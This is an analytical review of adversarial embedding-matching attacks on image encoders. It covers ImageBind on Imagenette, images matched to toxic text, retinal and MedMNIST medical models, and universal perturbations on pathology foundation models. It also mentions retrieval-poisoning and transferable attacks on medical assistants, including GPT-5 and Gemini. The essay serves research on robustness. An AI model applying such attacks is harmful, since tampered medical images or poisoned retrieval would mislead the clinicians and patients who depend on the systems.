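One example per encoder is enough to show that matched images exist for it, but the examples do not show how often the attack succeeds. The paper reports the same result on every image used and says that many of the printed examples were picked at random, but it does not say how many images were tried. For the encoders other than ImageBind, it gives no success rates, remaining distances or sizes of the pixel changes, so a reader can't tell whether Swin, for example, is as easy to match as ImageBind or needs changes several times as large.

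### The Imagenette experiment

The second paper, *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024), gives the missing count for ImageBind. It ran the attack on all 13,394 images of Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes that include a fish, a dog breed, churches, golf balls and parachutes.

They first measured ImageBind's ordinary accuracy with zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the classes. The model computes an embedding for each of the ten class names and one for the image, then picks the name whose embedding has the largest dot product with the image's. It misclassified 83 images, for an accuracy of 99.38%.

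The paper also plots the cosine similarities between pairs of Imagenette photographs, with one distribution for pairs from the same class and another for pairs from different classes. It describes the high accuracy as consistent with these distributions. Photographs of golf balls, for example, generally have embeddings closer to those of other golf balls than to those of churches. The paper therefore documents that embeddings are distinctive on average, even though it makes the sharpest claim against their being semantically meaningful.

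The attack needed a target embedding for each class. The target was the embedding of the photograph closest, in embedding space, to the average of all images in the class, so at least one real image was guaranteed to produce it. The attack then matched every image to the targets of the nine other classes, 120,546 runs in all, without an explicit perturbation bound. The paper reports that every run succeeded with changes too small to see.

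In a typical run, the cosine similarity to the target reached 0.98, while the average change per pixel value stayed below 0.03. The paper also reports two standard measures of similarity between the original and altered images, averaged over 1,000 random ImageNet examples. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the squared pixel differences shrink, was 47 decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0045, or roughly one of the 255 steps in an image file. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images, was 0.982. People would plausibly not notice changes this small, but none of the three 2024 papers reports testing whether people can tell the images apart.

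If the embedding is about 100 times as sensitive to attack directions as to random ones, as estimated earlier, then in a linear approximation random noise would need a typical size of 0.45, rather than 0.0045, to move the embedding as far as the attack does. That is nearly half the full range of a pixel value, and the embedding would still not move towards the target.

ImageBind gave the target class a probability above 0.9997 in all 90 cases printed in the paper, which cover nine altered versions of one source image from each class. Results elsewhere were less uniform. CLIPSeg, another model that combines images and text, gave one altered image a probability of 0.51 for its target class and 0.46 for its source class. One Open Images example received 0.67 for its target. These count as successes because the target ranked first, but they suggest that the closeness of a match varies between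 models and images.

The paper reports that ImageBind's "systematic accuracy" is 0%, "dramatically different" from its zero-shot accuracy of 99.38%. The 0% is a worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model still labels it correctly after the most harmful change that a search can find. The 99.38% is an average over photographs that were not chosen to cause errors. Both can be true of the same model. If one in a billion imperceptible variants of each photograph got the wrong label, an evaluation on random variants would give an accuracy of 99.9999999%, and a perfect search would give 0%.

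The word "systematic" obscures this difference. Salman and colleagues write that an ideal evaluation would draw random images from the distribution that an application will meet. Because this isn't feasible, they offer the matching attack as one of several practical approximations. But a search that follows the gradient towards the wrong class approximates random sampling poorly, because it selects images on which the model fails. In the same paper, random noise much larger than the attack's changes did not change the labels of the test photographs.

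The 0% is reliable as a worst-case figure, though, because an imperfect search can miss harmful images and make a model look too robust, but it can't make the model look too fragile. However, the attack had no fixed perturbation bound. Its changes stayed small in practice, but the result isn't directly comparable with studies that report accuracy under a set limit, such as 4/255 or 8/255.

### Matching an image to a sentence

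The question of meaning matters more for encoders like CLIP and ImageBind, because their usefulness depends on placing a picture near the sentences that describe it. *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) replaces the target image with text. The loss is still half the squared distance to the target embedding, which now comes from the text encoder.

The texts were 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). A run succeeded if ImageBind assigned the altered photograph the intended comment from among these texts. The success rate was 100% for comments of every length. One series matched the same photograph separately to each of the 68 one-token comments.

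This extends the second and third premises to pairs of an image and a text. A picture of a strawberry can have nearly the same embedding as an insult, and several copies of that picture that look alike can have embeddings close to those of several different insults. Text targets also seem to have taken more iterations to match than image targets. At a learning rate of 0.001, a run converged after about 40,000 iterations for a text target and about 25,000 for an image target. At 0.09, it took about 8,000 for text and 3,000 for images.

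Most of the pixel changes were tiny, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any one value averaged 0.09 (about 23 of the 255 steps) for one-token comments, 0.07 for two-token comments and 0.03 for three-token comments. A per-pixel bound of 0.02 would have ruled out a change of 0.09, even though only a few values changed that much and the altered images scored between 0.980 and 0.985 on structural similarity. The 100% result therefore applies to an unconstrained search. A search with a strict bound might do as well by spreading the change over more pixels, but this experiment didn't test that.

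### Why benchmarks might miss the pairs

Salman and colleagues acknowledge that their results seem to conflict with the impressive performance of models built on these encoders. They attribute this to the size of the image space, since nearly all the favourable results come from benchmark datasets, and even the largest covers that space very sparsely. They argue that predicting how a model behaves "in the entire space rather than on samples" requires a different kind of analysis.

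The 13,394 images in Imagenette are an extremely sparse sample of the possible images of ImageBind's input size. An image of that size has 150,528 values, and an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so there are 256^150,528 possible images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Even if we count only the images that differ from a given photograph by at most one level per value, there are 3^150,528 of them, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

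But estimating an average doesn't require covering the space of possible images, just as an opinion poll doesn't require asking everyone. With 83 errors in 13,394 photographs, the usual margin of error is about 0.13 percentage points either way, regardless of the number of pixels. The estimate does assume that future photographs come from the same distribution as the test set. Most of the images in the 362,000-digit count look like static, and it isn't clear what a semantically correct embedding of static would be.

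The argument is much stronger against anyone who takes a benchmark score as a guarantee. If a model labelled about 13,000 random photographs without a mistake, its true error rate could still be around one in 5,000, and we could infer nothing about its accuracy on images that an attacker chooses. A hospital or an airport that expects tampering has good reason to care about those images. The fourth premise is right about the worst case, but it does not make a worst-case failure evidence about ordinary photographs.

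Benchmarks can also expose weak distinctiveness on average, as they do in the group's own results. On Imagewang, which has 20 classes, half of them dog breeds, ImageBind's zero-shot accuracy was 75.37%. On ten random classes each from MS-COCO and Open Images, it was 62.9% and 68.88%. Salman and colleagues conclude that such models work well when classes are very different and less well when the differences are subtle. That finding required no attack, and it is arguably better evidence than the 0% of how well the embeddings sort the photographs people actually take.

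### Whether this is only another adversarial attack

The Florida State group's matching attack differs from an ordinary adversarial attack in that it uses no classifier. All three 2024 papers draw this distinction in nearly the same words. It answers the objection that the group rediscovered adversarial examples and gave them a grander interpretation, since researchers had known for a decade that tiny changes can fool image classifiers. An ordinary attack uses the gradient of a particular classifier to find an image just across one of that classifier's boundaries. A different classifier may draw its boundary elsewhere and still get the image right. In the matching attack, the altered image has the target's embedding, so every component built on that embedding should treat it as the target. The group uses ImageBind's zero-shot classifier only afterwards, to check the result.

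This reply follows logically when two embeddings match exactly, but the attack produces only approximate matches, for which the reply is a strong presumption. A cosine similarity of 0.98 still leaves an angle of about 11 degrees between the two embeddings, and a component that was very sensitive to this difference could in principle separate them. The 2024 papers check each altered image by classifying it, but do not test the same images on a range of later components, such as a search engine and a separately trained classifier.

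The reply therefore shows that the vulnerability is broad. It does not distinguish the method from earlier work, since Sabour and colleagues had matched embeddings without labels nearly a decade before. It also does not answer the part of the objection about meaning, because an image that fools every component at once may be as rare among natural photographs as one that fools a single classifier. Salman and colleagues maintain that ordinary attacks find isolated examples while theirs describes the structure of the space, but each matching run also ends at one image. To support their claim about structure, they have to show that the images around that one behave the same way, and their tests with added noise are meant to do this.

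Salman and colleagues also tentatively suggest that the pairs exist because nothing in a transformer requires inputs that ought to match to receive similar embeddings, and that adding components which enforce this might reduce the problem. They do not test the suggestion. They also mention adversarial training as a possibility, but say its effect on the matching attack is still unclear. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that embeddings are fundamentally limited. If a different training procedure could prevent the matches, the limitation would belong to particular encoders and their training, not to embeddings in general.

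## The same view tested on medical images

The Florida State group's 2024 papers used everyday photographs, in which a fish and a parachute are easy to tell apart. In medical images, two classes may differ only by a few tiny spots on a retina, and a wrong label can harm a patient. The group summarised its medical results in February 2025, in the abstract of *Semantic Understanding of Vision Transformer Representation Spaces for Enhanced Medical Image Classification*, and Shams and colleagues posted the full study that July. In both abstracts they state flatly that the embeddings are not semantically meaningful, but in the July paper's conclusion they write only that current transformers "may not be creating truly semantic representations", which is closer to what their experiments can support.

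### Models, datasets and pairs

The main model, MIL-VT, is a vision transformer made for fundus photographs. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) describes it as a standard small transformer with an added "multiple-instance" head. Multiple-instance learning suits medical images because doctors usually label a whole photograph without marking which patches show the disease. The head produces MIL-VT's patch embedding, which Shams and colleagues attacked separately from the class-token embedding.

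The model was a publicly available pretrained MIL-VT, fine-tuned on two sets of fundus photographs. The photographs in APTOS2019 are graded for diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) through mild, moderate and severe to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). RFMiD2020 has 1,900 photographs labelled either normal or diseased, and the diseased label covers many different conditions.

The other model, MedViT-L, is a hybrid of convolution and self-attention. Manzari, Ahmadabadi and colleagues designed it to resist adversarial attacks (*MedViT*, 2023). During training, they combine one image's features with the mean and variance of another's, which is meant to make the model rely more on shape than on texture and to smooth its class boundaries. The Florida State group attacked it on two sets from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images. bloodMNIST contains 17,092 microscope images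 of normal blood cells in eight classes, and dermaMNIST contains 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories.

The group set aside 20% of each fundus dataset for testing and used a random subset of those photographs as source images. They paired each source with a target that had a different true label, then ran projected representation matching (PRM) from the source towards the target.

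The paper does not give the number of pairs behind its success rates. It probably used about 200 per dataset, because the APTOS percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 199 and the RFMiD percentages to whole numbers out of 200. With that many pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way for a rate near 74% and about 3 for a rate near 5%.

### What happened to the labels

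A match counts as successful if the model gives the altered image the target's true label. Accuracy is the percentage of images labelled correctly. The last column is the sum of the accuracy after the attack and the match success rate.

| Dataset | Model and embedding | Bound | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Match success rate | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, patches | 0.02 | 81.3 | 5.03 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
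| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, patches | 0.10 | 81.3 | 5.03 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, class token | 0.02 | 81.3 | 6.03 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, class token | 0.10 | 81.3 | 5.53 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, patches | 0.02 | 87.2 | 27.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, patches | 0.10 | 87.2 | 27.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, class token | 0.02 | 87.2 | 26.5 | 73.5 | 100 |
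| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, class token | 0.10 | 87.2 | 26.0 | 74.0 | 100 |
| bloodMNIST | MedViT-L | 0.10 | 91.1 | 17.8 | 85.5 | 103.3 |
| dermaMNIST | MedViT-L | 0.10 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 73.5 | 125.0 |

The attack reduced accuracy on the fundus images to below chance. Accuracy was 5–6% with five grades, where random guessing would get 20%, and 26–27% with two labels, where guessing would get 50%. So the attack moved the embeddings towards a chosen class rather than just scrambling them, and the predicted labels changed to match.

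Shams and colleagues conclude that the patch embedding is marginally more robust than the class token, but their data don't support a ranking. With about 200 pairs, the gaps between the two amount to at most five images, and on APTOS the patch embedding has the lower accuracy after the attack.

### The bound did not limit the attack

Raising the perturbation bound from 0.02 to 0.10 lets each pixel value change by up to five times as much. But no rate in the table changed by more than one percentage point, and two of the match rates on APTOS and RFMiD stayed the same or fell. This suggests that the 0.02 bound was not limiting the attack.

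The image-quality scores support this. On a 0-to-1 scale, a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of P decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 10^(−P/20), an average that gives large changes more weight. The APTOS score of 42.55 decibels corresponds to a change of about 0.0075, or 1.9 of the 255 steps. If every value had changed by the full 0.02, the score would have been 34 decibels. Most values therefore stayed well within even the tighter bound.

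The next table converts all the scores this way. The paper averages the quality scores over 1,000 random examples per dataset, which seems to be more runs than it used for the success rates. The conversions are typical values, because the paper averages decibels rather than pixel changes.

| Dataset | PSNR, altered vs source | Change from source, in steps of 255 | SSIM, altered vs source | PSNR, altered vs target | Difference from target, in steps of 255 | SSIM, altered vs target |
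| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APTOS2019 | 42.55 dB | 1.9 | 0.972 | 28.66 dB | 9.4 | 0.764 |
| RFMiD2020 | 43.47 dB | 1.7 | 0.982 | 27.45 dB | 10.8 | 0.742 |
| bloodMNIST | 55.53 dB | 0.43 | 0.997 | 12.73 dB | 59 | 0.401 |
| dermaMNIST | 53.05 dB | 0.57 | 0.995 | 14.53 dB | 48 | 0.553 |

The attack succeeded about equally well at both bounds, so the experiments don't show how small the bound must be before it starts to fail. For MIL-VT, that might happen at 0.015 or at 0.002. This matters when comparing encoders, because two models that are both vulnerable at 0.02 may differ greatly at smaller bounds. Repeating the runs at four or five bounds below 0.02 would have shown where the attack starts to fail.

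The changes to the blood cell images are small. An image file stores pixel values in whole steps, so saving the image erases any change of less than half a step. If the 0.43-step change were spread evenly over the pixels, saving would erase the attack. In practice some values change more than others, so part of the pattern would survive. Rozsa and colleagues tested a rounded copy of each altered face for this reason, but the medical study doesn't report such a test. Rounding matters to an attacker who has to submit a file, but it doesn't affect the argument about meaning, because the encoder still maps the unrounded image to an embedding.

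Another odd result is that attacking MedViT-L, the model designed for robustness, took only about a quarter of the pixel change that attacking MIL-VT did. The two attacks used different datasets and learning rates, so this doesn't show that MedViT-L is more fragile, but it does suggest that mixing features between training images gives little protection against an attack on the embedding.

### Why a quarter of the matches fail

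Shams and colleagues say they matched the embeddings closely in all cases, and attribute the failures mainly to the classifier's errors. This explanation has some merit, because if the model mislabels 18.7% of the APTOS targets, even perfect matches would succeed in only 81.3% of cases.

The observed rates on APTOS are 5 to 7 points below the 81.3% ceiling, so classifier errors could account for roughly three quarters of the failures. On RFMiD, the rates are 13 to 14 points below the 87.2% ceiling, so classifier errors could account for only about half of the failures.

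The pairing rule may explain some of the rest. In a two-class dataset, a source from one class always gets a target from the other. If 80% of the sources were diseased eyes, 80% of the targets would be normal ones, and a model that did badly on normal eyes would mislabel many more targets than its overall accuracy suggests. The paper doesn't report accuracy by class, so readers can't check this. Counting a match as successful whenever the altered image and the target receive the same label, correct or not, would have avoided the problem.

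This also affects how to interpret the 26–27% accuracy left on RFMiD. Suppose PRM perfectly matches an image of a normal eye to one of a diseased eye that the model misclassifies as normal. The altered image is then also classified as normal, which counts as correct. Some of the remaining accuracy therefore comes from the model's mistakes on the target images and isn't evidence that the attack failed on those images.

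### Two rows that cannot be right as described

Each altered image receives one label. When source and target have different true labels, that label can agree with the source's, which counts towards accuracy, or with the target's, which counts towards the match success rate, or with neither. The two percentages therefore add up to at most 100, and to exactly 100 when there are only two classes.

The RFMiD rows pass this test. The APTOS rows are also possible, since they leave about 18–21% of altered images with a third grade. The bloodMNIST row adds up to 103.3% and the dermaMNIST row to 125.0%, and both totals are impossible if every pair had different labels.

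The simplest explanation is that some MedMNIST pairs shared a label, since an altered image from such a pair can count towards both figures. If both figures come from the same pairs, at least 3.3% of the bloodMNIST pairs and 25% of the dermaMNIST pairs must have had matching labels. Random pairing without the different-label rule would produce many such pairs in a dataset dominated by one class. The paper describes the rule in detail for the fundus photographs but gives much less detail about the MedViT-L runs, so Shams and colleagues may not have applied it there. The two columns may also come from different runs, or one may contain a typing error. As of February 2026, the latest listed version of the paper, dated 10 July 2025, still has these figures.

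If same-label pairs are the cause, the mistake makes the attack look weaker than it was. DermaMNIST seems to be the mildest case, with accuracy falling by only 22.8 points, to 51.5%. Suppose exactly 25% of its pairs shared a label, the smallest share that allows a sum of 125%. All of those pairs must then have counted as correct. Removing them leaves correct predictions on 26.5% of all pairs, which is about 35% of the remaining pairs. A larger share of same-label pairs would make this figure lower still, so accuracy after the attack on pairs with different labels was at most about 35%.

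I would not lean on the exact MedViT-L figures in either direction.

 

### Whether 0.77 is "nearly identical"

The abstract claims that images from different classes can have "nearly identical" embeddings. The evidence is a set of average cosine similarities.

| Dataset | Altered image to its source | Altered image to its target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APTOS2019 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| RFMiD2020 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
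| bloodMNIST | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| dermaMNIST | 0.28 | 0.87 |

A cosine similarity of 0.77 leaves an angle of about 40 degrees between two embeddings, and 0.93 leaves about 22 degrees. The typical ImageBind run in the group's earlier work reached 0.98, or 11 degrees. Sabour and colleagues instead measured the share of the original distance between source and target that remained after an attack. Their attack on Caffenet left 12% at a bound of about 0.04. On that measure, a similarity of 0.77 would correspond to 48% and 0.93 to 26%, if all embeddings had the same length and each source started at a right angle to its target.

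The right angle is only an assumption, because the paper doesn't report how similar the sources and targets were before the attack. Its other figures leave a wide range of possible angles. On RFMiD, an altered image with average similarities lies 68 degrees from its source and 40 degrees from its target, so the source and target could be anywhere from 28 to 108 degrees apart. At 28 degrees, their similarity would be 0.88, and the attack would have moved the embedding away from the target. The table alone doesn't rule this out, but it is very unlikely, because similarity to the target rises steadily in the run the paper plots.

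A second missing baseline is the similarity between unaltered photographs of the same class. If two diseased eyes typically score 0.75, an altered healthy eye at 0.77 is about as similar to diseased eyes as they are to each other. If they typically score 0.95, the altered image is an outlier that falls on the wrong side of a class boundary. Subtracting the average embedding first, as Pulfer and colleagues did, would have made either baseline easier to interpret.

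The paper also plots the projections of a few embeddings onto six principal components, the directions in which a sample of embeddings varies most. The authors justify this by noting that similar embeddings have similar projections. But the argument depends on the converse, that similar projections imply similar embeddings. This isn't true in general, because two embeddings can agree in six directions and differ in the other 378.

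On every dataset, the altered images are on average much closer in embedding space to their targets than to their own originals. We can interpret this result without a baseline. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's "breakaway risk" measures this kind of failure. If doctors would read the altered photograph and the original the same way, the encoder is unstable in the worst case, whether or not 0.77 counts as nearly identical.

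### What doctors would see

Shams and colleagues say that the projection step keeps the meaning of an image unchanged for medical experts, but they did not ask any. They relied on visual inspection and on the two quality scores, both of which average over the whole image.

The average change per pixel is a poor guide here because a lesion can be tiny. Mild retinopathy may appear in a photograph as a single small spot. An average change of 0.0075 could come from a change of 0.075, or 19 steps, in 10% of the pixels and none elsewhere. In a 384 by 384 pixel image, those pixels could form a patch of about 121 by 121, which is large enough to add or remove a lesion. An encoder should respond to such a change.

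The tighter bound makes this unlikely for the eye images. At 0.02, no value can move by more than about five steps, which leaves little room to draw a lesion. The attack still worked as well as it did at 0.10. Shams and colleagues ran the attack on MedViT-L only at 0.10, but the average changes were so small that no more than about 0.05% of pixel values could have reached that limit. Ophthalmologists would probably grade the altered photographs like the originals. The claim about meaning depends on this, and a blind test with a few dozen pairs would have been an easy way to check it.

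A related weakness is that the study treats all label differences as equal. Turning a mild case into a moderate one counts the same as turning a healthy eye into one with proliferative disease. By the study's stability criterion, neighbouring grades should have similar embeddings because they are similar conditions. A table of success rates for each pair of grades would show how much of the 74–76% comes from distant grades.

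Fundus photographs also resemble each other. The altered APTOS images differ from their targets by about 9 steps and from their sources by about 2, a ratio of about 5. For bloodMNIST the ratio is nearly 140, so the blood cells show more clearly that images that look quite different can have similar embeddings, although the eye disease example is more alarming.

### The missing comparisons

Shams and colleagues call the vulnerability "inherent to the representation mapping structure" and say it applies to all models with a similar structure. To support this, they would need to test encoders that differ in the relevant ways, but they tested no adversarially trained or purely convolutional encoder. MedViT-L isn't purely convolutional because it contains self-attention.

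Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) provide something close to both in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They trained convolutional networks on five other MedMNIST datasets, covering colon tissue, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound, and attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at a bound of 4/255 (about 0.016). The accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks fell to almost 0%. Adversarially trained networks of the same design kept an accuracy of 57% to 74% under attack, compared with 73% to 84% on unaltered images.

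*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* reports a similar pattern for five convolutional networks on skin cancer images. All five were highly vulnerable after standard training, and adversarial training helped some designs much more than others.

Neither study shows what PRM would do to the same networks, because these attacks target a classifier's output and Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Still, it is hard to blame self-attention for a fall to 5% when convolutional networks fall to 0%. If the same architecture keeps most of its accuracy after different training, "inherent" is too strong a word until someone has run PRM on an adversarially trained medical encoder.

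### Later attacks on medical encoders

MIL-VT is small and dates from 2021. Newer medical systems increasingly build on foundation models, which are large encoders trained on very many unlabelled images and reused for different tasks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacked seven such models, all made for microscope images of tissue.

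Their separating attack lowers cosine similarity, as Pulfer and colleagues' does, but it uses the same noise pattern for every image instead of computing a new one each time. They optimised the pattern over a set of training images, then added it to images outside that set. To test the effect, they trained a linear classifier for each encoder on the class tokens of unaltered images showing nine types of colorectal tissue.

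A pattern optimised on the UNI2-h encoder reduced its accuracy to 12.27%, about what guessing among nine classes would give. The same pattern also reduced the accuracy of encoders whose internals were not used to make it. Virchow2 fell from 97.23% to 25.52%, and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. On six tumour classes from a separate dataset, accuracy fell by about 20% across the models.

To make the pattern transfer to other encoders, Wang and colleagues randomly masked parts of the input and dropped some of the attention while computing gradients. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to the encoder it came from and less to the others, because it relied on quirks of that one model. Optimising the pattern on several encoders in turn spread the damage more evenly but reduced it on each.

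In their plots, the embeddings of different tissue types form well-separated clusters before the attack, as they should if the encoders are distinctive on average. When the pattern is added, the clusters collapse into one another. A single fixed pattern is therefore enough to make these encoders fail on images that were not used to optimise it, so the failure is broader than a list of separately constructed pairs would suggest. However, it still requires a pattern that a microscope would be unlikely to produce.

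Other work targets systems that combine images with text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system uses embeddings to find relevant material, which a language model then uses to write an answer. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) describes an attack that optimises one image to have a high cosine similarity to many clinical queries at once, so that the system retrieves it for unrelated questions. *Medusa* (2025) pursues a similar goal against systems whose internals the attacker can't see.

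*When Background Matters* (2026) extends transferable attacks to commercial models that answer questions about medical images. Its method achieved overall attack scores of 0.418 against GPT-5 and 0.394 against Gemini, compared with 0.336 and 0.275 for an earlier method. Removing one CLIP-based component made the attack collapse on every model tested, so the attack seems to depend heavily on what that one encoder has in common with the target models.

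## The view that embeddings track classes through features people do not use

The altered images also fit a second account, which other researchers developed for image classifiers years before the Florida State papers. Both sides accept that embeddings separate classes on ordinary photographs, as Salman and colleagues' plots for Imagenette confirm. On the second account, encoders do this partly by using patterns that people don't use. A search that alters those patterns can give a photograph of a healthy eye the embedding of a diseased one without visibly changing the photograph. Encoders also ignore some changes that people would notice at once.

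If this view is right, the embedding contains plenty of information about classes, but in a form that doesn't match human vision. The evidence comes from experiments on the cues that networks use and on the changes they don't respond to.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the account a precise form. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, and scale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

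E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the dataset. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has changed every image, within the perturbation bound, to make y · f(x) as small as possible.

Suppose "furriness" has a usefulness of 0.6 for telling cats from trucks, and no permitted change shifts it by more than 0.1. Its worst-case usefulness is then at least 0.5. Suppose a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.8, but it adds up tiny contributions from thousands of pixels, so a permitted change can shift it by 3. Its worst-case usefulness is −2.2, which means it points strongly to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call features like this texture useful but non-robust.

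Ordinary training rewards accuracy on the training images, so it favours the texture, which predicts the class better than furriness does. On this account, adversarial examples exist because an attack can exploit the model's reliance on the texture.

The account also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably pick up similar textures. Wang and colleagues' noise pattern transferred between pathology encoders, which fits this account, although they had to suppress the first encoder's quirks to make it transfer well.

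### Training on images that look mislabelled

A small perturbation might carry real information about the target class, or it might exploit a defect that has nothing to do with that class. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on the perturbations:

1. Take a training image with its true label, say a dog.
2. Choose a target class, either at random for each image or by a fixed rule, such as "every dog becomes a cat".
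3. Use projected gradient descent to change the image slightly until an ordinarily trained classifier labels it a cat.
4. File the altered image under "cat". It still looks like a dog, so to a person the whole dataset seems mislabelled.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on this dataset alone.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new classifiers did well on the ordinary photographs. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reports an accuracy of 88% for the version with random targets. Those classifiers were trained on hardly any correctly labelled images, and the link between the altered pictures and the label "cat" came from the perturbation. If the perturbation had merely exploited a defect in the first classifier, learning it would not have helped the new ones recognise real cats.

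The fixed rule is a harder test because everything a person can see in the training images consistently points to a wrong label. A classifier that learned the visible features would call real dogs "cats" and get almost every test photograph wrong. Ilyas and colleagues report that classifiers trained under this rule also generalise to the ordinary test set.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is even closer to the Florida State attack. They took a random training photograph x₀ and used gradient descent to change its pixels until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of an unrelated photograph x. This is embedding matching without an explicit bound on the perturbation. The resulting images tended to look more like x₀ than like x, but Ilyas and colleagues gave them x's label and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary photographs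 with good accuracy but had almost no robustness to attack. The result held when the new network had a different architecture, so it can't come from copying the old network's weights.

Training on matched images can therefore teach a network to recognise real photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such images show that an embedding contains no class information. However, these experiments used convolutional networks, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The evidence also comes from the retraining rather than the matches themselves, since Sabour and colleagues could match embeddings on an untrained network too.

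The same test would work on medical images. Researchers could alter several thousand fundus photographs so that their embeddings match those of photographs with other grades, label each with its target's grade, train a new model on them, and test it on unaltered photographs. If the model graded these well, the alterations would have to contain patterns that accompany the disease. If it did no better than chance, the view that MIL-VT's embeddings track disease through hidden cues would be much less plausible. Shams and colleagues report no such experiment.

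### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Gabriel Goh pointed out that robust features can leak into the version with random targets. For example, a plainly visible feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack might be able to shift it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the labels, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the image's new label, which restores a faint correlation. A new network can learn from this correlation, and the same feature appears at full strength in real photographs. Goh showed that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points.

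The fixed rule prevents this leakage. If every cat is labeled "dog", a shift of 0.1 only reduces how strongly the feature indicates the wrong label, from 1 to 0.9. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed-rule dataset partly for this reason. They add that networks trained on it learn the link between hidden features and labels better than the one between visible features and labels.

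Eric Wallace suggested that the new network simply distils the old one. He showed that networks can also learn from unperturbed images that a moderately accurate model has mislabelled. Such a model might label a horse on grass as a frog because many frogs in its training set had green backgrounds. A network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it a little in recognising real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but say it amounts to their own hypothesis, because copying the old network's features helps classify new photographs only if those features are good predictors.

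Preetum Nakkiran objected to this view by showing that some adversarial examples are just defects. He constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. He also made an artificial dataset of squares on which ordinary training produces vulnerable networks only if the labels contain errors or the network overfits. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such defects exist, and reply that they meant to claim only that useful features cause some of the vulnerability, so removing the defects would leave the rest. The debate about causes has continued, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names another candidate in its title. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

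Nakkiran's result also suggests an easy test, which is to run the altered eye photographs through encoders that were not used to make them. Perturbations that transfer between networks tend to carry features a new network can learn from, while his non-transferring perturbations carried none. Whether the perturbations in the photographs transfer would therefore give some indication of which kind they are.

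### Model metamers

The experiments so far concern cues that a network uses and people don't. To find what a network ignores, researchers synthesise model metamers, images that give a network the same internal activations as a reference photograph. The term comes from vision science, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Jenelle Feather and colleagues made them into a test of networks against human perception in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). The procedure has four steps:

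1. Run a photograph through a network and record the activations a in one layer.
2. Start a second image from random noise.
3. Change the second image by gradient descent to reduce ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖, where a′ stands for its own activations in that layer.
4. Show the result to people and ask them to name the object.

This is the matching attack with a different starting point and no tight limit on how much the pixels can change, so a metamer may look like anything.

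*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of Feather's group. Feather's group tested more than a dozen networks and gave people 16 categories to choose from. People could still make some sense of metamers from early layers, but metamers from deep layers resembled noise, and people named them correctly at close to the chance rate of about 6%. The same happened with two networks for recognising spoken words. Changes to the training data and method helped somewhat, adversarial training most of all, but none closed the gap between people and the networks.

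Feather's group also found that how well people recognise a network's metamers closely tracks how well other networks recognise them. If one network's metamers look like noise to us, other networks trained on the same task usually fail to recognise them too. Networks therefore seem to differ from each other as well as from humans. They seem to largely share hidden cues, since perturbations transfer between networks and new networks can learn from them, but much of what a standard network ignores appears to be specific to that network.

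### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) named the failure that metamers expose, in which the content of an image changes but the network's response does not.

Xu and colleagues explain this view using two overlapping regions in the space of all inputs. One contains every input that people would put in the same category as a reference image, and the other contains every input that the network would. The network is too sensitive if it leaves out inputs that people would include, and too invariant if it includes inputs that people would leave out. A matched eye photograph is an example of both, because the network separates it from its original and groups it with its target, while people would do the opposite.

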